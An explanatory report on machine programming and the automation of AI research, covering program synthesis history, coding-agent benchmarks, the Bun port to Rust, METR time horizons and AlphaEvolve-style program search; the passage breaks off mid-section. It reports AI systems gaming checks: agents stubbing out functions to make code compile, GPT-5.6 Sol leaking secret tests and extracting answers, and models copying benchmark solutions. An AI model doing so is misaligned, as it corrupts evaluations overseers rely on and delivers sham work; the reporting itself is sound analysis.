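# Automated machine programming and the automation of AI research

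## What machine programming is

Machine programming is the automation of writing, testing and tuning software. For most of the history of computing, it meant tools that did tedious work for programmers, such as turning a formula into machine instructions. But language models now write code, and AI systems are software too, so the field raises the larger question of what happens if machines can write and tune the software of other machines.

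The usual definition comes from *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues, 2018), a position paper by researchers at Intel and MIT. It defines a machine programming system as any system that automates some or all of the work of turning a user's intent into a running program and maintaining that program. The paper divides this work into intention (capturing what the user wants), invention (finding a procedure that achieves it) and adaptation (making the procedure run well on particular hardware and maintaining it). *Simulation Intelligence* (Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how AI and scientific simulation might merge, broadens the term slightly to potentially include hardware development.

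The words "some or all" make this definition very wide. It covers a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, as well as a system that turns a one-line request into a finished application. The question "can machines program?" therefore has no useful yes-or-no answer. A useful answer has to specify which steps the machine takes over, and on programs of what size.

### Trained models and domain models

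The word "model" has two meanings in this field, and the two are easy to confuse because both kinds of model make predictions.

A neural network is a long series of calculations that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the desired output on one example after another, and each time adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting network is called a trained model. A language model is a trained model that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given stretch of text.

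A domain model is a description of how some part of the world responds to actions, which a computer can run to predict the results. Lavin and colleagues give the example of a simulator for turbulent flow in the core of a nuclear reactor. An engineer can change the shape of a channel in the simulator and see the predicted flow without experimenting on a real reactor. A domain model accounts only for what its programmers included. Lavin and colleagues also cite climate simulations of coastal erosion, which leave out urbanisation and mining and so cannot predict how a new harbour would affect the coast.

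The categories overlap. Engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate a slow simulator, and that network is both a trained model and a domain model. More importantly for this report, a trained model can write a domain model, as when a language model produces the source code of a simulator.

### Search, training and agents

Search means generating many candidates, scoring them and continuing from the best. The candidates may be chess moves, plans or whole programs. To find a program that sorts lists of numbers, a search might start with a thousand rough attempts, run each on a hundred test lists, keep the attempts that sort the most lists correctly, and make variations on those.

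The evaluator is the procedure that produces the scores. In the sorting example, it is the set of test lists together with the rule for counting successes. *Toward Code Generation* (Lee, Gottschlich and Roth, 2021) uses the older term "fitness function" for a measure of how well a candidate program meets its requirements. An evaluator can also be a stopwatch, a simulation or a human judge. The search will exploit the gaps in any evaluator. For example, a program that stores the right answers to the hundred test lists gets a perfect score but cannot sort any other list.

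Gottschlich and colleagues point out that training a machine learning model can be seen as a search for a program in which only the numbers inside a fixed kind of function can vary. This restriction makes very large searches possible. When they wrote, networks with a million adjustable numbers were becoming standard, while certain logic-based methods of constructing programs could solve problems with at most about a thousand true-or-false settings.

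After its first and longest stage of training, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is the further training that turns it into a useful assistant or agent. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the score can be whether the code passes its tests. Because reinforcement learning changes the weights, any improvement carries over to the next task. An ordinary search over programs can use the same tests, but it returns only a program and does not change the weights.

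All of this uses compute, the field's word for calculation and for the hardware that performs it. Training a large network and running thousands of candidate programs both take a great deal of compute.

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. It might write a function, run the tests, read the error message and change a line, then keep testing and editing until the tests pass or its budget runs out.

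### From punched tape to language models

People have wanted to automate programming for nearly as long as computers have existed, but what they meant by it kept changing. The software engineer David Parnas traced the phrase "automatic programming" in 1985, while arguing that nobody could build trustworthy software for the American missile-defence programme. The oldest paper he knew of dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. In its "automatic" system, the programmer would write a short code such as CLA and the machine would punch the right holes. Such a system is now called an assembler, and people no longer think of it as automating a programmer's job.

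Most of the larger systems that carried the label in the early 1950s were also modest. According to Backus (1978), who led the development of the programming language FORTRAN at IBM, they provided a "synthetic" computer whose instructions were easier to use than the real machine's. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, recalls exaggerated talks that suggested the systems had almost human abilities to understand a user's needs. On closer inspection, they did clerical work and were full of exceptions. He also recalls that many programmers underestimated what could be automated. They saw themselves as a priesthood and thought it foolish to imagine that a mechanical process could write an efficient program.

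*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes FORTRAN's aim as letting IBM's next large computer, the 704, "code problems for itself" as well as human coders could. The programmer would state a numerical procedure in something close to mathematical notation, and the compiler would produce the machine instructions. In one job, a programmer wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. This is a single case, and Backus and colleagues concede that an example they chose themselves is seldom a good measure. The programmer also still had to get the statements right, and the first run gave wrong output because he had made a mistake in one of them.

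Parnas concluded from this history that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". The human still worked out the procedure but wrote it in a more convenient notation.

Program synthesis was an attempt to get past that limit. Here the human states what the result must satisfy and leaves the procedure to the machine. Manna and Waldinger (1970), in *Towards Automatic Program Synthesis*, outlined a way of doing this by proving theorems, and Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, worked it into a single deductive system. One of their examples is the integer square root. The specification requires, for any whole number $n \geq 0$, a whole number $z$ such that

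$$z^2 \leq n < (z+1)^2.$$

For $n = 10$ the answer is 3, since 9 is at most 10 and 16 is more than 10. Nothing in the formula indicates how to find 3. In general, write $P(a)$ for the condition on the input $a$ and $R(a, z)$ for the relation that the output $z$ must bear to it. The machine then has to prove that

$$\text{for all } a, \text{ if } P(a), \text{ then there is some } z \text{ with } R(a, z).$$

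The proof must be constructive, meaning it must show how to find $z$, not just that some $z$ exists. Each step of the proof has a corresponding program fragment, and the fragments from the complete proof together form the program.

A correct proof guarantees that the program meets its specification. In 1978, however, Manna and Waldinger had no working implementation. The method also requires the human to write a specification instead of a program, and mistakes in specifications are easy to make. Manna and Waldinger's specification for sorting requires the output to be in order *and* to contain the same elements as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would be provably correct. Gottschlich and colleagues add that deductive methods in general rely on carefully engineered rules for each kind of problem, so they tend to work in one domain at a time.

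Genetic programming searches for programs through a process modeled on natural selection, without proving them correct. It keeps a population of programs, scores them, discards the weak ones, and makes new programs by altering and recombining the survivors. GenProg, a system that Gottschlich and colleagues describe, used this method to repair bugs. Given inputs and the outputs they should produce, it searched for a change that made the faulty program produce those outputs. Because the method relies on tests rather than a proof, many changes can pass while leaving the underlying fault in place or introducing a new one.

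Automated machine learning, which became its own field in the 2010s, applies search to building trained models. Anyone who trains a neural network has to choose how many layers it has, how they connect and how large each adjustment to the weights should be. Automated machine learning trains networks with many combinations of these settings and keeps the combinations that do best on data not used in training.

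Language models that write code arrived soon afterwards. In 2018 Gottschlich and colleagues still listed it as an open challenge to build a system that could solve problems on the scale of a programming competition or a college programming course. They also thought that most of the material people learn to program from, such as tutorials and textbooks, was unsuitable for learning methods that need large amounts of data. Language models turned out to learn from such material in bulk, along with public code. In 2021 Lavin and colleagues cited GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code inside a programmer's editor, as an early example of translating natural language into a programming language. Coding agents then added the ability to run the code and correct it.

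Parnas's verdict may not fully apply to coding agents, even if English can be called the newest higher-level language. He expected no drastic improvement in reliability unless the input stopped describing an algorithm, and he doubted that such input would be practical for systems with tight limits on time and computing capacity. A request to a coding agent often describes no algorithm, so the input has changed in the way he thought might matter. He also warned that people make mistakes when they write down what they want, just as they do when they write down how to get it, and that warning has held up better.

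### What machine programming is not

A coding assistant such as the original Copilot covers a small part of machine programming. It proposes lines of code while a person decides what to build, accepts or rejects each suggestion, and runs the tests. Machine programming also includes testing, tuning and long-term maintenance, whether or not a person is involved.

In automated machine learning, a person usually fixes the list of settings to vary beforehand, and the result is a trained model. Machine programming can produce any software, including a new training method that no one had put on a list of settings. The distinction is less clear when the software a machine writes is itself a recipe for training.

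Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. Machine programming could be part of this process, but it can also occur separately, as when a machine writes excellent payroll software without improving itself.

### From programming to the pace of AI

The argument that leads from all this to faster AI development is a chain of four claims.

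1. **Machines can program.** This has to mean more than translation from one notation to another. The machine must get from a loosely worded request to tested software of a useful size, with little human correction.

2. **Programming widens the reach of search.** A search needs some way to predict what a candidate would do, and an evaluator to score the outcome. Chess supplies both in its rules, and most fields supply neither. If machines can write simulators and scoring programs, search might work in many more places, provided that what they write is accurate enough to trust.

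3. **AI research is partly programming.** Researchers test an idea about neural networks by writing code, running it and measuring the result. They also have to decide which ideas deserve the compute, and skill at writing code does not obviously bring skill at choosing.

4. **AI development could therefore speed up.** By how much depends on the share of the work that is programming. If code takes up half of a team's time and the rest stays as it was, then even instant, flawless code only doubles the team's pace. Backus and colleagues had better odds in the 1950s: planning, writing and debugging usually took more than 90 per cent of the time that a problem spent on its way to an answer.

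## What writing a program automatically involves

Suppose a bakery wants a program that plans the morning's deliveries "so the van gets round quickly". It has one van and three customers, all on the same road: a café 10 minutes east of the bakery, a hotel 30 minutes east and a school 15 minutes west. The van leaves at 9:00, and the school kitchen accepts bread only until 9:30. Unloading is assumed to take no time. Turning this request into a fast and reliable program takes all three of the parts that Gottschlich and colleagues distinguish: intention, invention and adaptation.

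### Intention

The request leaves out most of what the program needs. "Quickly" could mean the least total driving or the earliest last delivery. The school's deadline is missing because everyone at the bakery already knows it. Nobody has decided what the van should do when it cannot reach everyone in time.

A reasonable specification would be to find a route with the least driving among those that visit every customer exactly once, arrive before each deadline, and return to the bakery. Without the requirement to visit every customer, the best route would involve no driving.

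Describing complex behaviour in the detail a machine requires is laborious, and Gottschlich and colleagues observe that it soon becomes "just programming by another name". When people describe things to each other, shared background knowledge fills most of the gaps. Before language models, researchers coped with incomplete descriptions partly by restricting which programs a system could consider. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, works out how to rearrange text from a few examples, often only one, because it considers only programs in a small language designed for that job. Researchers also combined several kinds of description. The Storyboard Programming Tool accepted diagrams, examples and fragments of code together, so that each could make up for what the others left out.

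Language models already have some of the background knowledge. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI trained its flagship model of September 2026 to fill routine gaps from context and to ask a question when the answer could change the result. An agent built on such a model might well ask the bakery about opening hours. But if it doesn't ask, it can't learn about this particular school from general knowledge of bakeries.

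A coding agent often works towards a set of tests, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Even the bakery's small problem leaves room for several kinds of bad test. The routes school–café–hotel and school–hotel–café both reach the school at 9:15 and take 90 minutes in total. A test that accepts only the first will reject a correct program that returns the second. A test that also checks for a fuel estimate will reject every program whose author wasn't told to include one. A test that checks only the 90-minute total will accept the route café–hotel–school, which takes 90 minutes but reaches the school at 10:15.

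All of these faults turned up in the tests that AI companies used to measure coding ability. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems drawn from real open-source Python projects. The system being tested receives a description of a bug or missing feature, and the code as it was before the project's programmers addressed it. It must change the code without seeing the tests. A change passes only if the tests for the new behaviour succeed and the tests for existing behaviour still do. OpenAI created this set in 2024 from an older, larger one to remove unfair problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

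Their review missed many faulty problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers each re-examined 138 problems that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The description of one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, mentions one fault in a function, but the tests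 cover three.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong system often failed, and the share among the other 362 is probably much lower. Even so, the faulty problems number about 82, or roughly one in six of the whole set. A system that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure further improvement.

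Some systems also passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and the Django version that introduced it, which it could only have known from its training data. It had recalled the missing requirement, which is a different skill from working out what a user wants.

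OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks, but had withdrawn that recommendation too by July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review pipeline that relied largely on AI agents marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4 per cent), and a panel of engineers marked 249 (34.1 per cent). Both reviews found overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, and tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the pipeline did so in 4.1 per cent. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, counted only tasks that could not be solved as described and put their share at 15 to 24 per cent.

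The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for only about 70 points of that score, so the leading system must also have passed a fair number of broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

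OpenAI gives a plausible reason for this. Programmers on these projects wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion. Much of the specification was in that discussion, but the benchmark kept only the tests and a short description.

### Invention

Once the bakery has decided what it wants, the system has to work out a procedure. Older synthesis systems searched through possible programs. The number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, and in 2018 Gottschlich and colleagues reported that such methods had trouble producing programs longer than a dozen or so lines. In a coding agent, a language model writes a complete draft in one go, and the agent then runs the draft and uses the results to improve it.

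For the bakery, the first draft might always send the van to the nearest customer not yet visited. The program crashes when the agent runs it, because the file of deadlines contains the text "9:30" where the program expects a number. The error message gives the line, and the agent adds a conversion. The program now runs and produces the route café, hotel, school. A test then fails, with a message showing that the van reached the school at 10:15, after the 9:30 deadline.

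This second message is more useful than the crash report because it points to a fault in the rule itself, which changing a single line won't fix. The agent replaces the rule with a procedure that lists all six possible orders, discards those that miss a deadline and keeps the shortest of the rest. Only the two orders that begin with the school meet every deadline, and they are the same length, so either will do.

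At each step, the agent needed an error to detect that something was wrong. If the tests had checked only the total driving time, the nearest-customer rule would have passed. The agent would have stopped there, and this gap in the specification would have left a fault in the program, which would deliver the school's bread 45 minutes late.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on longer jobs the agent has to compress its earlier work. Digitalic points out that this compression can erase the reason an attempted correction failed, and the agent may then try it again. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an experimental feature that keeps notes when earlier work is compressed and retrieves requirements, failed attempts and test results from earlier in the session.

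### Adaptation

The bakery's program now gives correct answers, but it will be too slow if the business grows much. With 10 customers there are about 3.6 million possible orderings, and a computer that checks a million a second needs about four seconds to try them all. With 15 customers there are about 1.3 trillion, and the same computer needs about 15 days.

A much better procedure records the quickest way to serve each set of customers on time, for every choice of the last customer visited. For 15 customers, this takes a table of 245,760 entries. Finding this procedure is arguably invention again, and Gottschlich and colleagues expect the parts to overlap like this in most real tools. Adaptation in the narrower sense comes afterwards, with decisions such as how to arrange the table in memory or divide the work among the processor's cores. The best choice depends on the machine. Since the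 late 1990s, programmers have made such decisions with autotuners, which produce many versions of the same calculation, time each on the actual hardware and keep the fastest.

Adaptation also covers moving a program into another language. Gottschlich and colleagues describe verified lifting, a method that translates certain numerical programs and then proves that the new version computes the same results as the old one. Large programs rarely come with such a proof, so a translator has to rely on tests.

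The largest well-documented case is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which the programmer decides when to release each piece of memory. Mistakes in those decisions kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically at the right point, and its compiler rejects most programs that would use memory after releasing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust over 11 days in May 2026 under Sumner's supervision. The agents ran on an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner's account is detailed, but he works for Anthropic and so has an interest in the result.

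He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. The work ran as about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents active at a time. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or corrected code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

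After the agents had translated every file, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became their next list of jobs. They then worked through the failing tests, file by file, until none remained.

Sumner mostly watched the output and fixed the process when it went wrong. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code undid each other's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked the agents to make the code compile, and they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but were useless. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

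Bun's tests greatly helped the port. They are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and run against the finished program, so they apply equally to the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once the full suite passed on every platform, and says he did not skip or delete any tests. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, but no one has tested this estimate.

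The tests gave good evidence that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version in the situations they covered, but they didn't show how it behaved in others. By July the port had produced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner says that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the expression from the version that users receive. One such expression did necessary work, so a feature that refreshes web pages during development broke in some projects, though it still worked in versions built for debugging.

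Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had written 64 where the original used a much larger number, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test reached the lower limit, so the tests missed the problem, but real projects ran into it.

Sumner says all 19 are fixed, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, has run on it since June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is still in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees are weaker.

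So the port is strong evidence that agents can now do large-scale adaptation. It is much weaker evidence about intention, because the old program already defined the right behaviour for nearly every input, while the bakery has no old program to copy.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Single cases like Bun do not show how reliable agents are across different kinds of work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the best-known attempt to measure this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, and the agent itself may finish in ten minutes or fail after a whole day.

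METR first times people with relevant expertise on each task. It then has the AI system attempt the same tasks, over 100 of them in the version it used in mid-2026, ranging from a few minutes of human work to a full day. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. In simplified notation, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

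$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $b$ describes how steeply success falls off. At $t = h$ the formula gives exactly one half.

The horizon shrinks quickly if the user wants more reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which imply a $b$ of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about one in four tasks that take a person eight hours, and it would reach 95 per cent success only on tasks of under four minutes. The fitted curve is less trustworthy that far from the middle, but the drop in success on longer tasks matters to anyone who delegates work. At 50 per cent reliability, somebody has to find out which half of the results are wrong. Good tests make this quick, but without them a person has to read the code, which may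 use up much of the time saved.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a system as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

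The estimated horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The spread is so wide because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge a system like Sol, and the 50 per cent point depends heavily on them. If METR counts those attempts as successes, the curve barely falls within the range METR tested, and the formula puts the 50 per cent point far beyond the longest task. If METR discards them, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks,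 while the suite's longest tasks take about a day.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. A system that steals the answer might still have been able to solve the task, so counting the theft as a failure may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low. Counting it as a success measures a skill other than solving the task. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

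METR has since moved towards harder and more varied tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the systems' designs useful.

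Success rates in ordinary work are also lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Even the most cautious figure for Sol suggests a rate above 50 per cent in both groups. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated both the lengths and the success rates itself, and its tasks differ from METR's. But one would expect a gap in this direction, because somebody had already worked out what a right answer would be for most of METR's original tasks, and in daily work that is often part of the job.

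### Which part is weakest

On this evidence, intention is the weakest of the three parts. An agent can use a compiler, a test suite or a stopwatch to detect that its procedure is wrong or slow, and it can easily try again thousands of times. It has no comparable tool for detecting that the specification is wrong. Only the person who made the request can fully check that, and people often find out what they wanted when they see a program do something else.

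The SWE-bench audits caught mistakes made by humans, and a machine can hardly be blamed for failing to guess a function's name, but that doesn't help the bakery. Three engineers reviewed each problem solely to find unfair tests and still missed dozens, so a busy customer will probably do worse. OpenAI's agent-based review of SWE-bench Pro suggests that machines can help find such faults, although it reported less than half as many weak tests as the engineers did.

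The ranking is less certain for large new systems, where a failed attempt may combine a misunderstanding with a bad design, and success rates like OpenAI's do not separate the two. It is clear enough for the bakery, where an agent can probably write the program and make it fast in an afternoon but still needs somebody to tell it that the school kitchen closes at 9:30.

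## Searching for programs

Once somebody has settled what a program should do, and a machine can measure how well a program does it, the machine can look for a good program by trial and error. Such a search has four parts: a space of programs it could in principle produce, a way to propose changes, an evaluator that scores each candidate, and a budget of time and compute. The systems in this section all run some version of the same loop:

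```
archive = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose a program from the archive
    child  = propose a change to the parent
    score  = evaluate(child)
    add the child and its score to the archive, if worth keeping
return the best program in the archive
```

Suppose the bakery grows to 40 customers. The exact method would need a table of about 22 trillion entries, so the bakery has to settle for a program that finds good routes instead of the best ones. The starting program could be the old rule that sends the van to the nearest customer. Its score could be the average driving time over a hundred past mornings, with a heavy penalty for each missed deadline. One pass through the loop changes this program so that it considers urgent deadlines as well as distance, runs the new version on the hundred mornings and stores the result. The next pass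 may start from the new version or go back to the old one.

This is a search over programs, and the winning program can also plan tomorrow's deliveries. A search over moves in a simulated domain, covered in the next section, produces a plan for one situation.

### Random changes

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete machine learning algorithms in *AutoML-Zero*, starting from empty programs. Most earlier work on automated machine learning had only rearranged expert-designed components. Each candidate algorithm consists of three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for one example, and Learn adjusts the memory once the right answer is available. The functions can use 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

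A space this general contains very few good programs. Even for a trivial task, they can be as rare as 1 in $10^{12}$. The system tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so at the top speed blind sampling would need on average

$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ programs}}{10^{4} \text{ programs per second}} = 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about three years on one core, to find a single good program. At the bottom speed it would need about 16 years.

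Three years on one core is about three hours on the 10,000 cores that Real and colleagues used in their larger experiments, so this calculation doesn't rule out blind sampling for trivial tasks. But random search found nothing when they moved on to data that no line or plane could fit.

Evolutionary search reduces the computation needed by building on partial successes. Real and colleagues kept a population of programs, typically between 100 and 1,000 on each core. In each cycle, the system picked ten at random, copied the best one, usually made a random change to the copy, and removed the oldest program. The change could insert or delete an instruction, alter one of its inputs or constants, or randomize a whole function.

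A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a program needs four particular instructions, and a random guess gets each one right once in 1,000 tries. Blind sampling must get all four right at once, which takes about $1{,}000^4 = 10^{12}$ tries. If every correct instruction raises the score, evolution can find them one at a time in about 4,000 tries. Actual programs are harder to find this way, because half of a learning rule may score no better than none of it. On the easiest task that Real and colleagues measured, evolution was only five times as efficient as random search, but its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

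Given 100 tasks at once, evolution rediscovered a small neural network and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. In a later experiment on small photographs, the best evolved algorithm correctly sorted 84.1 per cent of unseen images into two classes. A hand-designed two-layer network got 82.2 per cent after tuning with the same total compute. The result was impressive for a search that started from nothing, but the search space could not express convolution, a technique that good image classifiers already relied on.

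### Language models as proposers

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes that run and often make sense, such as adding a deadline check to the bakery's rule. Each proposal takes much more computation than a random change, but the search needs far fewer of them.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was the first well-known system of this kind. A language model repeatedly rewrote one short Python function, and an evaluator ran each version. In mathematics, FunSearch looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The function gave each point a priority, which a fixed program used to build the set. FunSearch was therefore searching for a way to construct the set, and a few lines of code can describe a set with thousands of points. Google DeepMind (2025)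 describes the result as the first time language models had helped discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to much larger programs. The user supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then assembles a prompt from earlier programs and their scores, and a language model generates replacements for specific pieces of the current program. The evaluator can start with tests that take little compute and drop the candidates that fail them. A database stores the results and keeps some variety among the programs, so that the search does not use all its compute refining one early success.

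AlphaEvolve used two of Google's language models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to occasionally produce better ones. Their weights stayed the same throughout the search. Some newer systems also update the model's weights as they search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes *TTT-Discover* as adjusting them to the problem.

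The three systems differ in all four parts of the search:

| | AutoML-Zero | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Three functions built from 65 operations | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Proposer | Random edits | Small language models | Leading language models that see past programs and scores |
| Scoring one candidate | Under a millisecond | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Up to hours, on many chips |
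| Candidates per search | Trillions | Millions | Thousands |

The figure for AutoML-Zero assumes that 10,000 cores ran at the quoted speeds for five days. The other two columns come from Novikov and colleagues' own comparison. The systems worked on different problems, so the last row only roughly measures efficiency. But the later problems were harder, so that difference alone can't explain a fall as large as trillions to thousands.

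AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods and, after 15 changes, had a version that found a 48-multiplication method that works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they could not be applied recursively to larger matrices, where the savings matter most.

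Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction for about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent. Many of the gains were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

### Savings inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software and chips it uses to train and run its AI systems. One search was for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, and a good rule reduces this waste. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. AlphaEvolve found a rule only a few lines long that beat the existing one on recent workloads not used in the search. Measurements after Google deployed it everywhere showed that it recovered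 an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

Another search sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on a chip. Training Gemini, Google's family of language models, involves multiplying large matrices, and the kernel has to cut them into blocks that suit the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the block sizes, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The kernel had therefore taken up about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. The search took days, while engineers had previously spent months on such tuning.

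AlphaEvolve also found a 32 per cent faster version of a kernel that computes attention, the step in which a language model relates the words in a text to one another. Here the search edited code that a compiler had already optimised. An automatic check compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

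The saving in chip design is less certain. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the designers accepted the change for an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tools used later in the design process independently caught the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

These are all Google's figures for its own systems. The scheduling result is the best supported, because Google tested it on data outside the search and then measured it in live use. Others have since applied the approach elsewhere. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for instance, uses it on code that calculates with encrypted data.

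### Tree search for scientific software

A lot of scientific software has a natural score, such as how closely its predictions match measurements. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues built a system at Google that searches for such programs (*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, 2025). *Nature* published the paper in 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint.

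The language model receives a description of the task, the scoring rule, some data and, optionally, a research idea from the literature. It writes a program, which the system runs and scores. Every program becomes a node in a tree, attached to the program it revised. To choose what to revise next, the system computes a value for every program $u$ and takes the highest:

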